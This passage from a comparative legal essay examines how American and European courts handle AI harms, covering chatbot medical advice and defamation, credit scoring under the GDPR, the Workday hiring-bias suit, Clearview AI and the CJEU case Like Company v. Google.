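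Suppose an accountant gets off a long flight with one swollen, painful calf. A chatbot tells him that he has strained a muscle and should rest for a week, but he has a blood clot, which travels to his lungs. He survives but loses 80,000 dollars or euros in income and medical costs. In a similar real case in Florida, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another lawsuit, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

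The table compares what the accountant would need in California and in an EU country that has adopted the new directive.

| | Negligence, California | Product liability, California | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover chatbots? | Yes, if the company owed its users a duty of care | Only if a chatbot is a product, which the coordinated cases have yet to settle | Yes, because software is a product |
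| What was wrong? | The company did not take reasonable care | The design was defective, or the warnings were inadequate | The chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| How does he get the company's records? | Broad disclosure before trial | Broad disclosure before trial | A court order, once his claim is plausible |
| Who proves the cause? | He does | He does | He does, unless a presumption applies |
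| Can he get punitive damages? | Possibly | Possibly | Generally not |

The company's records could help the accountant in every column. Suppose they show that an earlier version of the chatbot told 95% of test users with these symptoms to see a doctor, and the current version tells only 70%. He could use this to show carelessness, a defective design or a lack of expected safety. In California he can demand such records even if he doesn't know they exist. In Europe he first has to show that his claim is plausible, but his chat log would probably be enough.

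California's courts also shift part of the burden of proof without legislation. Under a 1978 ruling by the state's supreme court, once a claimant shows that a product's design caused his injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The company would have to justify the new version of the chatbot, for example by showing that the old one had sent thousands of healthy people to emergency rooms.

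It is harder to prove the cause. Suppose 60% of people who get a clear warning see a doctor the same day, and treatment that day prevents 90% of such injuries. The chance that a warning would have saved the accountant is

0.6 × 0.9 = 54%.

An American jury may accept 54%, because it only has to find the link more likely than not. If only half of the people heeded the warning, the figure would be 45% and he would lose. A German judge normally has to be convinced of the link, so 54% would be far too low without a presumption.

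The directive might close that gap. If the accountant proves the defect, the court must presume that it caused his injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, and an untreated clot is a typical result of a missing warning. The presumption for difficult technical questions would help him less, because the doubt concerns what he would have done, which doesn't depend on machine learning. The company could still rebut either presumption, for example with messages showing that he had ignored his wife's pleas to see a doctor.

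European product liability law also has trouble with harm caused by words. In 2016 an Austrian newspaper mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The CJEU ruled in 2021 that inaccurate advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the definition of a product. A company could argue that a chatbot's medical advice is information too. The accountant would answer that a newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote, while the software itself produced the advice he received. That is a good answer, but it requires him to draw the same line between design and content that Conway drew in Florida. The EU settled in advance that software is a product, but left open the question that matters most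 for chatbots, which is whether their advice counts as information.

### False statements by chatbots

The new directive doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so neither the wedding planner nor someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal could use it. Their claims depend on older law. *Walters v. OpenAI* is the leading American example. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. The journalist checked the claim and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia for defamation.

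A trial judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, for three reasons. No reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he soon established that it was wrong. OpenAI had not been careless, let alone reckless about the truth, and Walters, as a public figure, had to prove at least recklessness under the rule from *New York Times v. Sullivan*. And Walters had suffered no loss. Each reason was enough to defeat the claim, so it is hard to tell how a Georgia court would treat a private person whose employer believed a similar accusation. The judge considered the evidence as well as the pleadings, but a trial court's decision binds no other court.

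*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was decided the other way mainly because the customer believed the chatbot and lost money as a result. The airline had also failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. A common law judge could consistently accept both decisions. Other disputes never reach a judge. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead. Tran uses this dispute to show how hard it is to decide which country's courts and laws should govern such cases.

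The German claimants in Hamm, Hamburg and Munich asked courts to forbid false statements, which a German court can do without proof of fault or loss. The court needs an unlawful statement, a defendant responsible for it and a risk that it will happen again. Two of the Georgia court's three reasons would therefore have been no defense in Germany. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped it in Georgia because they showed care, but similar evidence counted against the clinic in Hamm, where its quick correction of its chatbot showed that it had control over it.

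This difference comes more from what the claimants asked for, and from American protection of speech, than from the absence of binding precedent in Germany. If Walters had asked for damages in Germany, he too would have had to prove fault and a loss.

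## Data protection: which harms reach a court at all?

Someone injured in a crash knows it, but a person whose loan application a computer rejects may never learn why, and a person whose photograph is in a face recognition database may never learn that it is there. If courts can adapt only to the disputes that people bring, the law on such harms depends on who discovers them and who may sue.

The EU's GDPR covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person, gives that person rights, and requires every member state to have a regulator that enforces it. The United States has no general federal statute on personal data, only statutes on particular subjects, such as credit reports and discrimination at work. Some states have added their own.

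### What American federal judges get to decide

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, counted the disputes about AI in American federal court opinions. They searched a government archive for opinions that used the relevant terms in their first ten pages and found 727 up to April 2026. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559, the oldest from 2006. The team developed its categories by reading small batches of opinions together, then had the language model GPT-5 sort the rest. A check of 50 opinions gave an agreement score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

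In 217 of the 559 opinions, AI was only a tool in the lawsuit. Typically someone had submitted a document written by a chatbot, and the judge had to deal with it. The other 342 concern AI itself:

| Subject | Opinions | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 | 39% |
| Consumer protection, including misled investors | 86 | 25% |
| Data protection | 43 | 13% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 11% |
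| Discrimination and bias | 22 | 6% |
| Competition | 18 | 5% |

The paper's summary table gives a total of 469 instead of 559, apparently because it lists 127 opinions on AI as a courtroom tool while the text lists 217. The other six numbers agree, so the order in the table above is the same with either figure.

Companies were the defendants in 265 of the 342 opinions and the plaintiffs in 138. Companies mostly sued over intellectual property, and in 57 opinions one owner of an AI system was suing another. Much of what federal judges have learned about AI therefore comes from disputes between businesses over who owns it.

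Yu and Hutson then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of nearly 1,000 reported harms. Discrimination and unequal performance make up 15% of the incidents, more than twice their share of the opinions. System failures (26%) and disinformation and surveillance (8.5%) don't clearly match any of the court categories. Intellectual property, the largest subject in court, barely appears in the database. Yu and Hutson conclude that outcomes depend less on where AI causes harm than on "which harms are cognizable under existing statutes", meaning which harms the law recognizes as grounds for a lawsuit.

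The comparison is rough because a single researcher matched the two sets of categories and the database includes only reported incidents. The study also covers only federal courts, so it leaves out the dozens of ChatGPT cases in California's state courts, and its search missed opinions that refer only to an "algorithm". The study is good evidence that judges see an unusual selection of AI disputes, but it can't be used to estimate how many harms never reach a court.

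### Cases that end before a judge considers the harm

Many lawsuits over AI fail without any ruling on what the system did. One obstacle is standing, the requirement that a person who sues in US federal court has suffered a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied it strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, but had sent alerts about only 1,853 of them to outside businesses. The Court let those 1,853 sue over the alerts but not the other 6,332 (77%), because nobody outside the company had seen their files.

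European courts also require some damage before they award money, but much less of it. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR isn't enough by itself, but that the damage need not be serious. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is in itself damage. The case concerned Facebook profiles that strangers had copied in bulk, and the judges suggested that about 100 euros might be appropriate. Hardly anyone would go to court alone for that amount, so the low threshold helps most people only if someone can sue on behalf of a group.

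Arbitration is the other common obstacle. The terms of service that users accept often send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid group claims. The Supreme Court upheld such terms in 2011, even where state law would have struck them down. An arbitrator's decision sets no precedent, so these disputes produce no rule for later cases, whichever side wins. In the EU, a 1993 directive lists such clauses among those likely to be unfair to consumers. Yu and Hutson describe standing and arbitration as recurring obstacles, but they don't count the cases that ended because of them.

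Arbitration clauses matter less for people who never agreed to any terms, such as someone whose face a company copied from another person's holiday photo. Job applicants have usually agreed to some terms.

Immunity can also keep courts from examining a harm. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims that Facebook's recommendations had promoted terrorist content, so it never decided whether the algorithm had caused any harm. The theory that litigation weeds out bad rules depends on people challenging them, and each of these obstacles reduces the number of challenges.

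### SCHUFA: when a credit score is a decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then sued the authority in Wiesbaden, and in October 2021 the court there asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

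Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, said it made no decisions, because its clients decided whom to lend to.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered the article's conditions one at a time. The GDPR doesn't define a decision, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The score is therefore itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

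The judges also considered what would follow if SCHUFA were right. The agency wouldn't have to explain its score, because it hadn't made a decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. A company could then avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another make the decision.

The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a statute with suitable safeguards authorizes it. The CJEU also treats the article as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A right that people had to invoke would do little for those who don't know that software has scored them.

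The phrase "draws strongly" leaves room for argument. If a bank rejects 98% of applicants with low scores, the ruling clearly applies. At 60%, the answer would depend on how the bank's employees use the other information in the file, which the next court will have to examine. The rule came just over five years after OQ's complaint and applied to every credit agency in the EU.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the company must explain

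An Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month, because an automated credit check had found her not creditworthy. She went to the data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency appealed and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally. Its explanation also suggested that her credit was very good, which seems inconsistent with the refusal.

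CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the order. The city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. She sued again, and in 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU what an explanation has to contain.

The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person can demand an account of the procedure and principles the company "actually applied" to her data. The account must be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step meets the standard. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

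Suppose a score starts at 40 and an applicant needs 60. She gets 8 points for being at least 30, 10 for having lived at her address for three years, and 12 for having no unpaid bills. A 28-year-old who moved last year and has always paid gets

40 + 12 = 52,

so the company refuses her. With two more years at the same address she would have had 62 points. That tells her something she can check and dispute. But at the age of 30 she would have had exactly 60, and an explanation that mentions only the address would hide the part played by her age. Companies choose which comparison to offer, and the ruling gives little guidance on that choice.

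A company that withholds information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person requesting access may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever a business secret was involved, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. CK now has a strong right on paper, but by the time of the ruling, in February 2025, she had waited more than five years for the agency to obey a final order.

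American borrowers have had a statutory right to the specific reasons for a refusal since the 1970s, so the right to an explanation also exists outside civil law and the EU. American job applicants generally have no such right. HR Dive (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs accuse the company Eightfold AI of compiling reports on applicants without their knowledge, relying partly on the statute that governs credit reports.

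### Mobley v. Workday: the same gap in a hiring tool

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software to handle applications. All of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that no person had read it.

Mobley filed a discrimination charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in June 2021, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), and sued Workday in 2023. Without a general right to learn how software had ranked him, he relied on statutes against discrimination by race, age and disability. Those statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. According to the law firm Proskauer, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint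 in January 2024 because it didn't show that Workday was an employment agency.

Mobley's second attempt relied instead on the statutes' definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of one. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin accepted this theory. Rejecting candidates is a traditional function of employers, and an employer can't escape liability by delegating that function to someone else. If Workday's software performs it, as Mobley alleges, Workday is the employers' agent.

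SCHUFA and Workday both argued that they only supply a calculation and their clients decide. Lin and the CJEU both rejected this argument, and both worried that neither the supplier nor the client would be held responsible. Lin ruled less than a year and a half after the lawsuit began, but she decided only that Mobley's allegations were enough for the case to proceed, and her ruling binds no other court.

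Mobley has to show discrimination, whereas OQ didn't have to show that her score was unfair. His surviving claims rest on disparate impact, the idea that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact in employment cases since 1971. Yu and Hutson write that American law often requires proof of intent to discriminate, which is right for constitutional claims but overstates the problem for employment claims.

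Disparate impact is invisible to any one applicant. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 200 of 1,000 older ones. The older group's success rate is

20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

of the younger group's, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. To calculate it, someone has to know the ages of all 2,000 people.

A group action can pay for such an analysis. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead provisionally on behalf of applicants across the country. The bar at this stage is low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people.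 It also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether they applied to one of the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features or one of the nearly 500 that had not. Finally, it says that the applicants' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it. If so, the group may be unable to make the calculation its claim depends on. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. More than five years after Mobley's first complaint, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

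Federal courts also disagree on whether job applicants, and not only employees, may bring disparate impact claims over age. Lin held in March 2026 that they may, but HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite. An applicant who sues in Chicago or Atlanta would therefore lose a claim that has survived in San Francisco. In June Lin ruled that California's own statute can cover applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state.

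Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, but that there have been few lawsuits. Experts say this is partly because many applicants don't know when an employer uses such a tool. A regulator could investigate on applicants' behalf, and the EEOC supported Mobley in 2024. In April 2025, however, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact claims less priority. Mobley could continue without the agency, but an applicant who depended on it to investigate could not have.

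### Training AI on personal data

Under the GDPR, a company that trains a model on people's posts needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest. To rely on a legitimate interest, the company must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own.

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on the public posts of adult users in Europe unless they objected. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that later won the case about the clinic's chatbot, tried to stop it. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the association sent a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused the injunction on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start.

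The judges accepted Meta's commercial interest in developing AI as legitimate. Taylor Wessing (2025) considers their reasoning on this point important for any company that wants to train on customer data. According to Digital Policy Alert, the judges also accepted that training needs large amounts of data, and found that Meta's precautions tipped the balance in its favor. The Irish and Hamburg regulators had likewise considered the training possible under certain conditions.

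The Cologne case counts against the claim that courts must wait for harm, because the judges ruled before Meta had used any posts. They could do so because a statute had already created the right and an association could enforce it without finding an injured user.

Because the proceedings were urgent, the court had only eleven days to consider a difficult question. Its assessment was provisional, and the judgment is final only for the urgent proceedings. A full trial could still come out differently, but a later victory would help the users much less because it is very hard to remove one person's posts from a finished model. Associations also have to apply quickly. In August 2025 another German court rejected a Dutch foundation's similar application because it had waited too long.

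Italy's regulator acted faster than any court, blocking ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its release. It lifted the block about a month later, once OpenAI had given users more information and a way to object. In December 2024 it announced a fine of 15 million euros, partly because OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

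The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave a more durable answer. In September 2024, Ireland's regulator, which supervises most of the large American technology companies, asked the Board how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Board replied in December that legitimate interest can justify training, case by case, and that a trained model may contain personal data if someone can extract it. The second point resembles the Munich court's view of song lyrics. The opinion doesn't bind judges, but it gave companies one answer for the whole EU in about three months, without a lawsuit.

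In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing part of this answer into the GDPR. The amended law would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, and it would give people an unconditional right to object. A new exception would cover sensitive data, such as health information, that remains in a training set despite the developer's efforts to remove it. Privacy groups object that the change would favor one technology over people's rights. Developers would still have to weigh their interest against that of the people concerned, so the change would settle less than either side suggests. The companion amendment to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the GDPR changes are still a proposal.

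### Clearview AI: one database, three kinds of enforcement

The American company Clearview AI has copied billions of photographs from the internet and turned each face into a numerical pattern. Its customers, mostly police forces, upload a picture and get back other pictures of the same person. Almost none of the people in the database agreed to this, and most have suffered no loss they could prove.

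| Place | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Individuals and civil liberties groups | Settlements in 2022 and 2025 |
| Britain | The data protection regulator | Fine of 7.5 million pounds in 2022, still in dispute when an appeal tribunal sent the case back in October 2025 |
| France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands | The national regulators | Fines and penalties of about 96 million euros |

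The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face. Anyone whose rights under the Act are violated can claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that people can sue without showing any further injury. This statute accounts for many of the data protection opinions that Yu and Hutson found. Other states have rules on biometric data, but few let individuals sue.

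Standing nearly became an obstacle here too, although it was the claimants who argued that they lacked it. In 2021 a federal appeals court agreed with a group suing Clearview that they had alleged no concrete injury, and sent their case back to the Illinois state courts, as they wanted. A harm can thus be too slight for a federal court to hear and still entitle a claimant to 1,000 dollars in a state court.

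If the database held a million people from Illinois, the minimum award would total a billion dollars, far more than Clearview could pay. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, the company agreed to stop selling access to most private businesses nationwide. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of the class actions that gave the victims a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about 52 million dollars at the time. Shared among a million people, that would be 52 dollars each before legal fees. The stake also means that the victims gain if Clearview sells more searches of the database, which is one reason a group of state attorneys general objected to the settlement.

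In Britain, the argument has been about whether the regulator had any power over Clearview. A tribunal threw out the fine in 2023. It held that British data protection law did not cover Clearview's work because the company served only foreign law enforcement and similar clients. The appeal tribunal disagreed in 2025. More than three years after the fine, no tribunal had yet decided on appeal whether Clearview had broken the rules.

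The EU regulators agreed that Clearview had broken the GDPR, so they were more consistent than most of the courts in this field. But Clearview has no office in the EU, maintains that the GDPR doesn't apply to it, and is not known to have paid any of the fines. France added 5.2 million euros in 2023 because the company had ignored its first order, and the Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was looking into holding the directors personally liable. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria in October 2025. A criminal case could reach managers who travel to Europe, which a fine against a company without European assets can't do.

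## Supranational courts: how one ruling binds many countries

In the disputes over credit scores, local courts in Wiesbaden and Vienna put questions to the CJEU in Luxembourg, and its answers now bind judges in all 27 EU countries. A court is supranational if its rulings bind several countries, and Europe has two such courts that matter for AI. The CJEU interprets EU law. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, decides whether any of 46 countries has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Each court covers common law countries such as Ireland and civil law countries such as Germany, so one ruling can give both the same rule.

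### From a national court to Luxembourg and back

The usual route to the CJEU is the preliminary reference, in which a national court pauses a case and asks what a provision of EU law means. The parties can request a reference, but only the judge can make one. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, any national court may refer a question if it needs the answer to decide the case. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must refer it. Since a 1982 ruling about Italian wool imports, the CJEU has accepted three exceptions to this duty: the answer would not affect the outcome, the CJEU has already given it, or it is so obvious that no reasonable doubt remains. A court that relies on an exception must give its reasons.

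The judge who refers a question summarizes the facts and the national law, then asks something like "Must Article 15 be interpreted as meaning that...?" The questions are abstract because the CJEU interprets the law and does not decide who wins. The court may rephrase the questions. It normally presumes they are relevant, but it rejects hypothetical questions and those unrelated to the dispute as inadmissible.

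The parties, the member states' governments and the European Commission can then submit arguments. The French government can therefore try to influence a Hungarian case whose outcome French courts must follow. Three or five judges hear most cases, and fifteen sit as the Grand Chamber in the most important ones. If the case raises a new point of law, an Advocate General first publishes an opinion proposing an answer. The judges deliberate in secret and issue a single judgment without dissents.

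The judgment binds the court that asked the question and, as the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) explains, other national courts that face a similar problem. It normally covers past events too, because the CJEU is declaring what the provision has meant since it took effect. The case then goes back to the national judge, who finds the remaining facts, applies the interpretation and decides who wins. Two judges can still apply the same interpretation differently, for example if they disagree about whether a chatbot's answer follows an article too closely.

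### Case law without a doctrine of precedent

No treaty provision obliges the CJEU to follow its own rulings. In March 1963, when a Dutch tax tribunal's questions were practically the same as ones it had answered seven weeks earlier, the court repeated its answer and added that national courts were always free to ask again. Since then it has built up case law mainly by quoting itself. A judgment typically restates a sentence from earlier rulings, calls it settled case law, and takes one further step, much as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling built on SCHUFA. The CJEU rarely reverses itself openly, but it did in 1990, when it abandoned a 1974 ruling about the coffee trade mark HAG.

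National judges have less freedom to depart from the CJEU's rulings than German judges have to depart from those of their own Federal Court of Justice. A judge who disagrees with the CJEU may ask it to reconsider but may not rule against it. Under a 2003 ruling, people who lose money because a supreme court clearly ignored the CJEU's case law can claim damages from the state. The Commission can also sue the country. In 2018 it won such a case against France, whose highest administrative court had misinterpreted EU tax law without first referring the question to the CJEU. The CJEU's rulings are therefore fully binding, and closer in effect to English precedent than to the settled case law of France or Germany.

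The 2019 directive that created the text and data mining exception also gave press publishers a right over the online use of their publications. The CJEU is now building case law on this right, which matters for chatbots. On 12 May 2026 its Grand Chamber answered questions from an Italian court about Italy's version of the right, which gives the communications regulator a role. Rosati (2026) reports in *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law* that the judges held that Italy's model may be compatible with EU law, subject to some conditions. The next case on this right is about Google's chatbot.

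### Like Company v. Google

Like Company runs several Hungarian news sites. One of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, covers the area around Lake Balaton. Its articles are free to read, and its advertising income depends on how many people visit. In July 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó still hoped, after more than 20 years, to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium by the lake.

A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini, which was originally called Bard, to summarize the article in Hungarian. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the answer described a special pool 25 meters long, 15 meters wide and 5 meters deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic meters. It added that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures don't even fit together, since a pool of that size would hold

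25 × 15 × 5 = 1,875 cubic meters.

Like Company sued Google Ireland in a regional court in Budapest. It accused Google of reproducing its articles and making them available to the public through the chatbot between June 2023 and May 2024, and of using them to train the underlying models. It relied on the press publishers' right rather than copyright in the articles. This right does not cover "individual words or very short extracts".

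The CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) sets out Google's defense. Google said that it had not trained the chatbot in Hungary, that the answers reached no new public because anyone could already read the articles online, and that the exception for text and data mining would cover any copying. It also argued that most of the disputed answer was a "hallucination".

Early in the lawsuit, the publisher asked the Hungarian court to refer questions to the CJEU. It argued that both sides needed to know how the CJEU interprets the law while they could still adjust their claims and arguments. As a court of first instance, the Hungarian court had no duty to refer, but it agreed, noting that chatbots had appeared only after the EU adopted the legislation. The CJEU received its four questions on 3 April 2025.

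The Grand Chamber heard the case on 10 March 2026. The IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026) reports that the hearing lasted six hours, and Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU* reports that the Commission and several governments took part. The Advocate General, Maciej Szpunar, was due to give his opinion on 3 September but gave it on 3 November.

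| Question from the Hungarian court, shortened | Szpunar's advice |
|---|---|
| 1. Does a chatbot communicate an article to the public by showing part of its text? | It can, if its answers systematically reuse the article's wording in a recognizable way |
| 2. Does training a language model reproduce the texts it learns from? | Inadmissible, but his provisional view is yes |
| 3. If so, does the text and data mining exception permit it? | Inadmissible, but his provisional view is yes, as a rule |
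| 4. If a user asks about an article and the answer shows some or all of it, has the provider reproduced it? | It can have, depending on how the chatbot got the article and how closely it follows the wording |

Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026, and no date for the judgment was known.

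### Szpunar on training

Szpunar rejected the training questions for two reasons. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the press publishers' right covers only "online use" of a publication, which in his view does not include training. The answers therefore could not affect who wins.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he discusses training anyway, to help the judges in case they disagree with him. He warns that he will "sometimes express a provisional view only" on the hypothetical questions and may refine it in later cases. He thinks training involves copying but that the text and data mining exception normally permits it. He also rejects the argument, made by opponents of this reading, that the international treaty limit excludes generative AI from the exception.

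KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) describes two limits Szpunar would place on developers. They need lawful access, so they may not collect texts from obvious pirate sites or bypass technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts Google's own opt-out setting and robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages of a website to leave alone. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use might count if current programs can reliably interpret it. The Hamburg appeals court similarly judged the photographer's opt-out by what software could read in 2021.

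If the CJEU follows Szpunar's advice, it will not answer the training questions. Developers could cite a detailed opinion in their favor, but judges in all 27 countries would remain free to disagree with it. The opinion would have much the same status as Chhabria's remarks on market dilution, which were also about a question he did not have to decide.

### Szpunar's test for chatbot answers

Szpunar advised the CJEU to concentrate on the chatbot's answers. Gemini uses retrieval-augmented generation. When someone asks about the news, the software looks up current web pages and gives their text to the language model, which writes an answer from it. The Munich judges had to infer from ChatGPT's answers that the lyrics were in the model, but with retrieval, a news article doesn't have to be in the model.

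In Szpunar's view, such retrieval is an online use, so the press publishers' right applies. But the right protects only the way an article is written, not the facts it reports, because the EU did not want to give publishers a monopoly on the news. He sees a relevant reproduction in two situations:

- The chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall or a technical block on automated copying.
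- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original.

Suppose a chatbot answers that Kozsó has wanted to keep dolphins at Lake Balaton for more than 20 years. This repeats only facts, so it would be lawful if the article was freely accessible. An answer that retold the article paragraph by paragraph in nearly the same words could infringe. If the article had been behind a paywall and the software had bypassed it, even the short factual answer could create legal problems for Google.

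The provider is responsible for such uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken appropriate measures against them. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to this use.

According to Rijo, Szpunar thought that Like Company's own example does not appear to meet the test. The chatbot had invented much of its answer and so had copied little of the article's wording. But people may skip the article just as readily after reading an inaccurate summary as after reading a close paraphrase, and Like Company loses the same advertising income either way. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) suggests that a ruling against Google could help publishers whose traffic is shrinking and force Google to pay fees. Under Szpunar's test, however, Google could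 avoid much of that cost by making Gemini's answers shorter and less similar to the articles.

### Thin facts and missing evidence

The European Copyright Society, a group of independent scholars, had urged the CJEU to be cautious. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer et al., 2026) calls the reference "factually murky" because it confuses chatbots, language models and search engines, and also criticises it for mixing up copyright with the press publishers' right. The society fears that a rash ruling could push Europe towards an economy in which foreign multinationals rent out AI systems under license, without ensuring that authors consent or get a fair share of the money.

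The CJEU's summary of the request supports the complaint about the facts. It describes the chatbot's training as "string searching", which actually means searching a text for a particular sequence of characters. It also says that Gemini is not an information retrieval system, but then says that it uses Google Search to collect data. Szpunar considered the request clear enough to answer, but he set the training questions aside and treated the other two together, as the Society had suggested.

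The confusion arose partly because the Hungarian court referred the question before it had established how the chatbot produced its answers. The CJEU therefore received the question quickly but with few reliable facts. Schauer's warning about first cases also applies, because the first generative AI case before the CJEU concerns a summary that was mostly invented, which is a poor example of how chatbots normally use the news.

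Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, raised a different objection after the opinion appeared. He searched the opinion's 239 numbered points for claims that Szpunar makes in his own voice about the market, such as prices, licensing or traffic. A second reader did the same without seeing his results, and they reconciled their lists. They found 34 points with such claims, 18 of which cite no source. Schrepel accepts that claims without a source are not necessarily wrong, and he considers several of them standard.

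He mainly criticizes Szpunar's claim that the proposed rules leave publishers "in a strong bargaining position". Szpunar reasons that chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news, so publishers can withhold their articles and sell access. But he also notes that Google uses the same automated programs for its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find in search results.

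Suppose a news site gets 600,000 of its million monthly visits through Google's search results and earns 10 euros per 1,000 visits. If blocking the programs removed it from those results, it would lose

600 × 10 = 6,000 euros a month,

or 60% of its income. Google would lose one of several sites that report the same news. The publisher has a right to refuse, but it can hardly afford to use it. Schrepel adds that five competition authorities have examined the relationship between publishers and Google since 2020, and that the opinion cites none of them.

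This criticism mainly weakens Szpunar's claim that his interpretation strikes a fair balance. It does less to weaken the interpretation itself, which also rests on the purpose of the press publishers' right. The criticism also points to a limit of the preliminary reference procedure, in which the CJEU normally relies on the facts the national court sends. The Hungarian court had sent very few about the market. Chhabria, by contrast, could reject the authors' claim of market harm because they had to prove it and failed.

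### The question Munich did not refer

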